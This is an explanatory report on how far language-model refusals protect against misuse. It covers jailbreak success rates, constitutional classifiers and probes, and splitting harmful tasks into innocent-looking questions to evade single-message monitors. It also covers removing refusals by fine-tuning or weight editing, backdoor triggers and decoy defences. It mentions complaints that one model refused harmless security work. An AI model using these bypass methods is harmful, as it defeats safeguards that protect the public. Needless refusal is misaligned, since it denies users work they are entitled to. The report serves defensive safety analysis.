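Some jailbreaks also make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4 got 74% of GPQA questions right when asked in the ordinary way, but 49% and 32% under two jailbreaks that disguised the conversation. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. An attacker using the worse of these jailbreaks would get past the safeguards but receive unreliable scientific answers. Developers can't count on this, however, because the jailbreaks that AISI found left the models' accuracy almost intact.

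### What testers found in 2026

Later tests also show that safeguards have improved unevenly. When AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

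In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, compared four developers' flagship models under the same conditions. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks from mostly public techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They tested these on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these subjects.

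| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

For cybersecurity alone, breaking Grok 4.5 cost $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that some of the techniques came from forums and code collections that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Timm and colleagues usually adapted such techniques instead of copying them, because developers patch widely circulated jailbreaks. Someone who copies an old jailbreak word for word would therefore probably do worse than these figures suggest.

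The zeros are limited evidence of security because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work better against strong defences. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates or FAR.AI's less demanding test may explain the difference.

FAR.AI's automatic graders were also conservative, missing about 24% of successful attacks in a check against human judgments. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 68%, below the 75% needed to count.

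These weaknesses hardly affect the comparison between models, because the differences are too large for grading errors to explain. An attacker who can choose among the four can use whichever is easiest to break, so the strong defences of Claude and GPT protect the public only from misuse that Grok and Gemini are not capable enough to help with.

### How much of the delay comes from refusal training?

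Most tests of hosted models, including FAR.AI's, measure the model's refusals and the developer's other safeguards together. A few results separate the two, and in those, most of the protection comes from the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the clearest comparison. In 2025 tests of the company's first such classifiers, jailbreak attempts against Claude succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Claude's refusal training alone therefore stopped only 14% of the attempts, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. The tests used jailbreaks rather than plain requests, so the results don't contradict the high refusal rates that ordinary users see.

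AISI had a similar experience when it attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. It got past the models' own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers. AISI had earlier found that one model took five hours to break on biology but only 10 minutes on other subjects. This also suggests that refusal training alone adds little delay, since the model had it for both, though the developer may have trained it harder on biology.

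Refusal training has improved since, at least at OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, through changes to the model alone. If the classifiers behind the model still caught the same proportion of what remained, the whole system would also let through about a fifth as many attacks. That would be a substantial contribution, but OpenAI chose the test set, and a skilled attacker would look for jailbreaks that still work.

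OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI also reports that the gain holds over longer tasks, where safety training has often weakened.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because it trains them from a set of rules in plain language. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a banned chemical. A model writes many artificial examples of both, and the classifier learns to tell them apart.

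The 2025 system used one classifier to read the user's message and another to read Claude's reply. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the rate of wrongful refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 harmless requests. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it, they found one universal jailbreak. Attackers could also exploit the separation between the two classifiers, since a message and a reply may each look innocent on its own.

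The 2026 successor therefore evaluates each reply together with the request that prompted it. To save money, a very cheap check screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines only the ones that the first check flags.

That check is a linear probe. While Claude writes, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe needs almost no extra computation. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with the classifier's.

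Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
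| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large enough that the final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, so a developer can hardly argue that this kind of protection is too expensive. The design refused one request in 2,000 during the trial.

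The gain in security is less certain. If the final design were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody found one for the small-then-strong design during Anthropic's bounty either, but experts outside the programme later found several, with considerable effort and automated tools.

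Still, there is good reason to expect some improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with a classifier than two classifiers did with each other, so the two stages are less likely to fail on the same messages.

Low rates of wrongful refusal are also easier to achieve in some subjects than others. The figures above are for classifiers that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers with a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so that they block some requests that are probably harmless. It also intends them to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted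 users.

When these classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, they send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 then performs much like that model. An attacker who bypasses the classifiers therefore gains only the difference between the two models, and gains nothing if Opus 4.8 can already do the task and doesn't refuse it.

Automated attacks can also defeat classifiers. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, at a cost of about $330 in queries, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, for about $210. These figures exclude the months AISI spent developing the method. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

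### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that honest people also ask, so that no single question reveals the goal. Better training can't solve this problem for a safeguard that judges one request at a time.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to the press reports they cite, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

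In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) prepared 50 harmful multiple-choice questions about biology, keeping only those that weak models got wrong and that models with strong safety training refused. They then compared asking a model directly, using jailbreaks, and splitting each question into innocent-looking parts whose answers a weaker model combined.

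| Model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best result from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the most on GPT-5, the model that refused most reliably. It had no advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. Stronger refusals may therefore lead skilled attackers to use splitting, which refusals are poorly suited to stop.

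The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates an attacker's gain. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused, and the weaker model scored close to random guessing on its own, so the real gain is the improvement over guessing. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than making a weapon.

Suppose that 10,000 honest people ask about one of the parts for every attacker who does. Refusing to answer would obstruct those 10,000 people to slow down one attacker, who could probably find that part elsewhere.

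A monitor that checks a user's whole history has much more evidence than one that checks a single message, because an honest user is less likely to ask a whole set of questions than any one of them. If one honest user in 100 asks each of six questions, and their interests are independent, only one in a trillion will ask all six. Real interests are related, so the actual share is higher. A microbiologist, for example, might ask all six in a week.

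Brown and colleagues tested this idea. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One standard detector scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of a split task. When a larger model examined each user's most suspicious messages together, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still make the detector less accurate by hiding their questions among many innocent ones, or avoid detection by spreading their questions over several accounts.

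### What a host can do

A company that hosts its model can monitor, change and withdraw it. These powers matter as much as the refusals, because a refusal can fail without the company knowing, and logs let the company discover the failure and respond.

OpenAI uses several of these powers together. The system card for GPT-5.5 lists a conversation monitor, action against individual accounts and trust-based access alongside safety training. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitoring more context for high-risk users, so it can catch misuse spread over several conversations. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. Unlike a single message, an account's history provides evidence about users that they can't simply rewrite.

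Banning accounts can raise the cost of an attack far above the price of its queries. AISI ran its automated attack from accounts that were exempt from bans, and the attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. If the classifiers had blocked half of them and Anthropic had closed each account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. At a dollar each, the accounts would have cost ten times as much as the $330 of queries, and opening thousands of similar accounts might have attracted attention.

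AISI therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic instead of relying on judging single exchanges. Bans are less effective against someone who needs only a few queries. For example, a person who has a working jailbreak from a friend might get an answer before any pattern appears.

Hosts can also patch a bypass. Anthropic and OpenAI both developed specific protections after AISI told them about its automated attack. For Astra, OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, and it keeps a team on call around the clock for new ones. Outside testing can also continue after a launch. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and not tied to any one model's release.

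As a last resort, a host can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 before restoring it. A company that publishes weights cannot do any of this to copies people already have. Even a host has to find out about a bypass before it can respond, and it cannot take back answers the attacker has already saved.

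## What is left of refusals once someone can fine-tune the model or holds its weights?

Refusals offer almost no protection against someone who can change a model's weights and wants to remove the refusals. Doing so has cost about $50 to $1,200 in published cases, and the model usually lost little ability. Such a person is still limited by the model's knowledge and, if a company hosts the model, by how closely that company monitors its customers.

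### What removal has cost since 2023

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it was the most capable model that anyone could download. Meta had trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest version, with 70 billion weights, to reverse that training. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor, with one engineer doing most of the work.

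The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful test questions (79%), and the altered one refused three. The altered model also matched the original on two tests of general ability. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misclassify a useless answer as compliance. But the replies they published, including a threatening letter to a church, leave little doubt that the model complied.

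They kept their altered weights private. Other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that answered most harmful requests. Most of these started from the base model, which Meta had released without refusal training, so there were no refusals to remove. The same is possible whenever a developer publishes a base model alongside the chat version.

Removing refusals has also become easier. Since 2024 people have been able to suppress them by editing some of the weights, with no further training. The work used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much more accessible and popular, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

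The models people can alter are now far more capable too. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, managed 56. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports these results and puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That figure comes from a personal blog and is only a rough guide, but if it is right, the cost would hardly stop a criminal group.

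Many attackers would not need to spend it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The analysis was published for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the contrast fits AISI's finding that an open-weight model was much quicker to jailbreak than a well-defended closed one.

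### Fine-tuning services for closed models

A fine-tuning customer, in tier 4, can change a model's weights without seeing them. In July 2025, researchers led by FAR.AI showed in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) that this was enough to remove refusals from closed models. They bought fine-tuning for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to four hours.

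OpenAI and Amazon screened the training examples that customers submitted, but Google did not. Murphy and colleagues used Amazon's service to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku. Neither company's screening stopped the attack. They graded the fine-tuned models' replies to 60 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, which measures how useful a reply is as well as whether the model refused. Their strongest method consistently scored close to 1.

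Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate, but fine-tuning mostly avoided this. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked did about as well on a general knowledge test after fine-tuning as before it, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

Screening is difficult because the provider has to predict what a model will learn from a whole set of examples, most of which may be harmless. The provider could also test the finished model before handing it over, but a test could miss a change that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Murphy and colleagues trained some models to respond to such a trigger.

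Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model people can fine-tune amounts to "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", which is as capable as the original and will comply with any request. This is a fair description of an open-weight model but too strong for a hosted one, because the altered copy stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor or delete it. Providers also decide which models to offer for fine-tuning. Claude 3 Haiku was the strongest Anthropic model that Murphy and colleagues could fine-tune, so an attacker could not have used the service to alter the company's best model.

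OpenAI has since been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* list, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop new fine-tuning jobs for the rest. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying model, so a model altered before the deadline may outlast the service.

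OpenAI's notice gives no safety reason for the closure. Tessl, a software company, links it to newer models needing less fine-tuning. The closure makes this attack harder because a newcomer can no longer open an account and start a fine-tuning job.

However, the closure does not cover every seller of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Murphy and colleagues had removed the refusals from both models by July 2025, though they used OpenAI's service rather than Microsoft's.

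### Why removal is cheap

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC Sentinel article on terrorist misuse of AI, separates the question of whether a model has dangerous knowledge from the question of whether it will provide that knowledge to someone with terrorist intent. Teaching a model chemistry takes an enormous amount of text and computing power. An attacker who removes the model's refusals keeps the results of that training and only has to change a behaviour that was added near the end.

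Studies of the weights support this picture. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several of them. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusals by editing weights. One study found that the weights critical to safety made up only about 3% of the total and were separate from those the model needed for useful work. Another found that a model trained to avoid toxic text kept its ability to produce such text and learned to bypass it. Young cautions that safety may be spread more widely across the weights of newer models.

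Researchers have two main accounts of why refusal training is so shallow. On one account, it acts mostly on the first words of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose refusal training lowers p₁, the probability of a compliant opening, from 0.9 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The complete answer becomes 900 times less likely, even though the model can still continue from a compliant opening as well as before. Further training that restores p₁ to 0.9 makes the complete answer as likely as it was originally.

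The other account concerns activations, the intermediate numbers that Anthropic's linear probe also uses. A "direction", much like that probe, combines many activations into a single score. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed in 13 chat models that one such score largely controlled refusal, so someone with the weights would have only one score to suppress. Raising the score made the models refuse, and suppressing it mostly stopped them from refusing, with little change to their other behaviour.

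Later findings complicate this second account. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal can depend on several directions at once, and another group found that removing several worked better than removing one. But Joad and colleagues found that different directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused harmful and harmless requests. Young points out that a model may therefore represent refusal in several ways without an attacker having to remove them all.

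Other studies found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An altered model might therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. There is also evidence that later parts of a network can partly compensate when someone disables an earlier part, which would make some edits less effective than we would expect if a single direction controlled refusal.

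These disagreements matter most to people trying to build refusals that survive tampering, and less to attackers, who can change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it without knowing where in the network refusal is. The two accounts are also compatible, since a few directions might make the first words of a refusal likely.

### Removing refusals matters more in larger models

A published refusal rate describes only the unaltered model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models before and after their safeguards are removed. It covers Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, in sizes from half a billion to 405 billion weights. It removes refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly.

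To measure what each model knew, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure willingness, they used 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

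The safety gap is this product after removal minus the product before it. A model that knows a lot but always refuses scores zero, and one that always complies scores no higher than its knowledge allows. With invented figures for two models that refuse equally often, the calculation looks like this:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
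|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Both models lose their refusals to the same extent, but the large one's gap is twice as wide because it has more knowledge to release. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real Llama 3 models and summarised their study in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025). Larger models answered more of the hazardous biology questions correctly, the altered versions complied with most dangerous requests, and the gap widened as the models grew.

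The measure is crude because it doesn't correct for guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that always complied but guessed at random would still score about 0.25. Rescaling accuracy so that chance counts as zero would cut the small model's gap in the table to 0.16, but the large model's only to 0.59. The original measure can therefore understate how steeply the gap grows.

Dombrowski and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk.

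Removing refusals does not give a model abilities it never had. In one experiment that Young reviews, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. This is somewhat reassuring when the model is weak, but less so as new releases become more capable.

Before publishing a model's weights, developers could measure how much more dangerous the model becomes when its safeguards are removed. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek did this. Meta reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not disclose its methods or results, and the researchers knew of no evidence that it had tried to remove the safeguards before those tests.

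### Are newer models harder to alter?

Newer models are not consistently harder to alter. Young tested this in November 2026, after the developer of a new editing method reported that older methods were increasingly failing on recent models. The new method adjusts parts of the network to make the model's internal response to harmful requests resemble its response to harmless ones, rather than looking for a refusal direction.

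Young compared five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied the new method and three or four older methods to each model, with the same limit on the search for a good edit. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

After the older methods, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than its predecessor. After the new method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one increase, for the older methods on OLMo, was clearly larger than chance might produce between runs. In Gemma, the increase after the older methods came from requests for malicious code, and the result reversed on the public test sets.

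Some newer models do resist some edits. A 37-point difference could hinder a person who runs one method once and accepts the result. But Young capped the search at 100 trials, and an attacker can search for longer, try another method or choose a different model. Young also did not test fine-tuning on harmful examples, which anyone with the weights can do.

There are also reasons for caution in the other direction. Young ran the new method only once on each model, and nobody had checked the automatic judge against human ratings of edited models. Although Young limited how far the edits could change the first word of replies to harmless requests, some edits still damaged the models' abilities, so a low refusal rate does not prove that an edited model is useful.

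An earlier study of 24 open models, also in Young's review, found that how easily an edit removed refusals depended mainly on the model's safety training and architecture, not its size. This suggests that developers can influence how well refusals resist removal. Some researchers are working on training meant to make refusals survive such edits, but a newer model's refusals are not necessarily harder to remove.

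### Altered models for sale

By early September 2026, a Palo Alto start-up was selling hosted access to a version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that Z.ai had released the original the month before. The start-up advertises AI that "doesn't say no", but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models would not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

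Customers can use the altered model through a web browser or an API, without knowing how to remove a refusal or run a model. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) notes that the service also spares them the huge download and the hardware, which makes abuse easier. Free altered models had already made it unnecessary to know how to remove refusals, but hardware was still an obstacle when the model was too large for a home computer.

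Such a customer fits none of the six tiers exactly. He may have no more skill than a casual misuser in tier 1, and he never holds the weights, but he gets much of what a tier 5 attacker gets. Developers can therefore no longer assume that only skilled people will use a model without its refusals.

The company says that the altered model keeps all of the original's reasoning and coding abilities. Young's results are a reason to test that claim, since edits can reduce a model's abilities. Pixel Magazine reports that the altered model solved 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, by the company's own count, and that closed models such as GPT-5.5 led in some of the company's comparisons. A score that high suggests that the model kept much of its skill, even if it lost some.

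The company markets the service to people who test computer defences by attacking them, and there is demand for it. Many customers had complained that Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. A security tester who cannot get help from a model with strong safeguards has a legitimate reason to pay for one without them. But the service is also open to criminals, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

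A hosted service restores some control that a download lacks, because the seller can monitor and vet its customers if it chooses to. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the company offered customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits and was working on preventing violence, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

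## What could carry the security load that refusals cannot?

Keeping a model's weights secret and checking who its users are come closest to being security boundaries, but neither helps once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. This is harder to undo than refusal training, though an attacker who has the missing material can teach it to the model with few resources.

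Refusal training makes a model decline dangerous questions but leaves it able to answer them, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the model never learned the information needed to answer, the attacker must find that information, then train the model on it or supply it with each question.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject from a model's pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a classifier to recheck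 the suspect documents in the last stage of pretraining and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

To test what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so they discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on it, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

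The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not restore the knowledge, so a law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

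Ten thousand steps is still not much work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker has suitable text. Finding that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker wouldn't need the questions, but dangerous material could be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in.

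The attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. An extra defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the passage, a person could read it without the model. That is a fair point about single facts, but it is less reassuring about a long project, where a model could also explain the passages and help when something goes wrong.

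Filtering also works against only some harms. Writing a threatening message to a former partner requires no rare knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

Anthropic's own trial had a more modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, which cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third. For example, if an unfiltered model scored 55% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a filtered model would score 45%.

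A training-data filter is not a security boundary, because it does not distinguish between users. A virologist and a would-be poisoner get the same model, with the same knowledge missing. The filter works best against people who lack the removed material or don't know how to use it, and honest specialists bear most of the burden. On a hosted model, the developer could reduce that burden by giving trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

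### Filtering in protein models

Specialised biological models are a harder test because their developers usually publish the weights. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing the weights.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by guessing amino acids that have been hidden in the chain. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

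Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The filter had more effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models gained only about 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as unfiltered ones did (plausible range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. Retroviruses accounted for most of the losses, and the effect on several other families was small or unclear, so filtering a model "for viruses" may weaken its performance much more on some viruses than on others.

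Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one processor, or about $80, and most of the relevant data is public. A model 4.6 times as large cost roughly three to six times as much to restore. If cost kept rising about in proportion to size, restoring a model with some 300 billion weights would cost $8,000. Cost is not a substantial obstacle for the models Maiwald and colleagues tested, though they think it could become one for much larger models.

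Their tests measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a reliable way to infer the ability to cause harm from that skill. A separate collaboration led by Scale, an American AI company, found that harmful knowledge may persist in biological models trained on filtered data, such as Evo 2, and that common techniques can recover it.

Despite these weaknesses, filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after a model is released, according to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with contributors from 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

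### Training a model to resist alteration

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the refusals hard to remove. One such defence, TAR, simulates the attack during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to be harmful, then adjusts the original so that the copy would still tend to refuse. Another, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that the changes that would make the model more harmful also make it worse at everything else. The attacker would then have a model that complies but performs poorly.

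Both defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. The more effective was a simple edit to the weights. These are the shares of harmful requests that a Llama model with 8 billion weights answered in one of their tests:

| Training | Before the edit | After the edit |
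|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| With SEAM added | 2% | 73% |
| With TAR added | 5% | 26% |

The figures after the edit favour the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full effect on average. TAR resisted the edit much better than SEAM, though the edit still increased TAR's harmful answers fivefold.

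Kuo and colleagues then added the edit to the attacks that the model is trained to resist, which cut success rates by 10% to 20%. But developers can still train a model only against attacks they think of, and an attacker can use any other attack while the knowledge is still in the model. These defences therefore make some attacks on the weights harder without creating a boundary against the person who holds them. The defended models were also generally worse at following ordinary instructions.

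### Making an altered model untrustworthy

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) accepts that attackers will remove a model's refusals. It describes models trained to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous requests after someone edits the refusals away. For example, a procedure might look complete but contain one false quantity or temperature. Security teams have long used decoys in this way, such as fake documents planted for intruders to steal.

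Russinovich tested the defence on eight models, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After these seven were attacked, an AI judge found a fatal flaw in between 51% and 90% of their answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. A human expert confirmed about 86% of the fatal flaws in a sample, but also found flaws that the judge had missed in the undefended models' answers. Correcting for these missed flaws roughly halves the benefit.

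Errors deter an attacker if answers are slow to test. Suppose each laboratory attempt takes a week, attempts are independent, and every answer without a fatal flaw works. The judge rated about 81% of Qwen3-14B's answers free of fatal flaws without the defence and 10% with it, so the expected time to a success would rise from a little over one week to about ten. The same altered model is more useful to a hacker, who can quickly test code by running it.

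An attacker can also compare many answers to the same question, since correct details may recur while errors vary. Comparing 64 answers per question produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker can also partly repair an altered model by fine-tuning it on the answers of a different altered model, which cut fatally flawed answers from 83% to about 30%. The defence is useless if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, and it does nothing against a jailbreak of the unaltered model.

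Decoy answers could also hurt innocent people. Someone who downloads an altered model for legitimate research might get a confident but false answer about a dangerous chemical, and a wrong temperature can injure the person following it. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of ordinary flawed answers. He considers building reliably safe decoys an unsolved problem.

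### Testing the worst case before release

If a developer can't be sure that any of these protections will last, it can alter the model before release and test how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. It fine-tuned a model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, giving it a web browser for the biology tasks and tools for writing and running code for the cybersecurity tasks. The altered model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk threshold in both subjects. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

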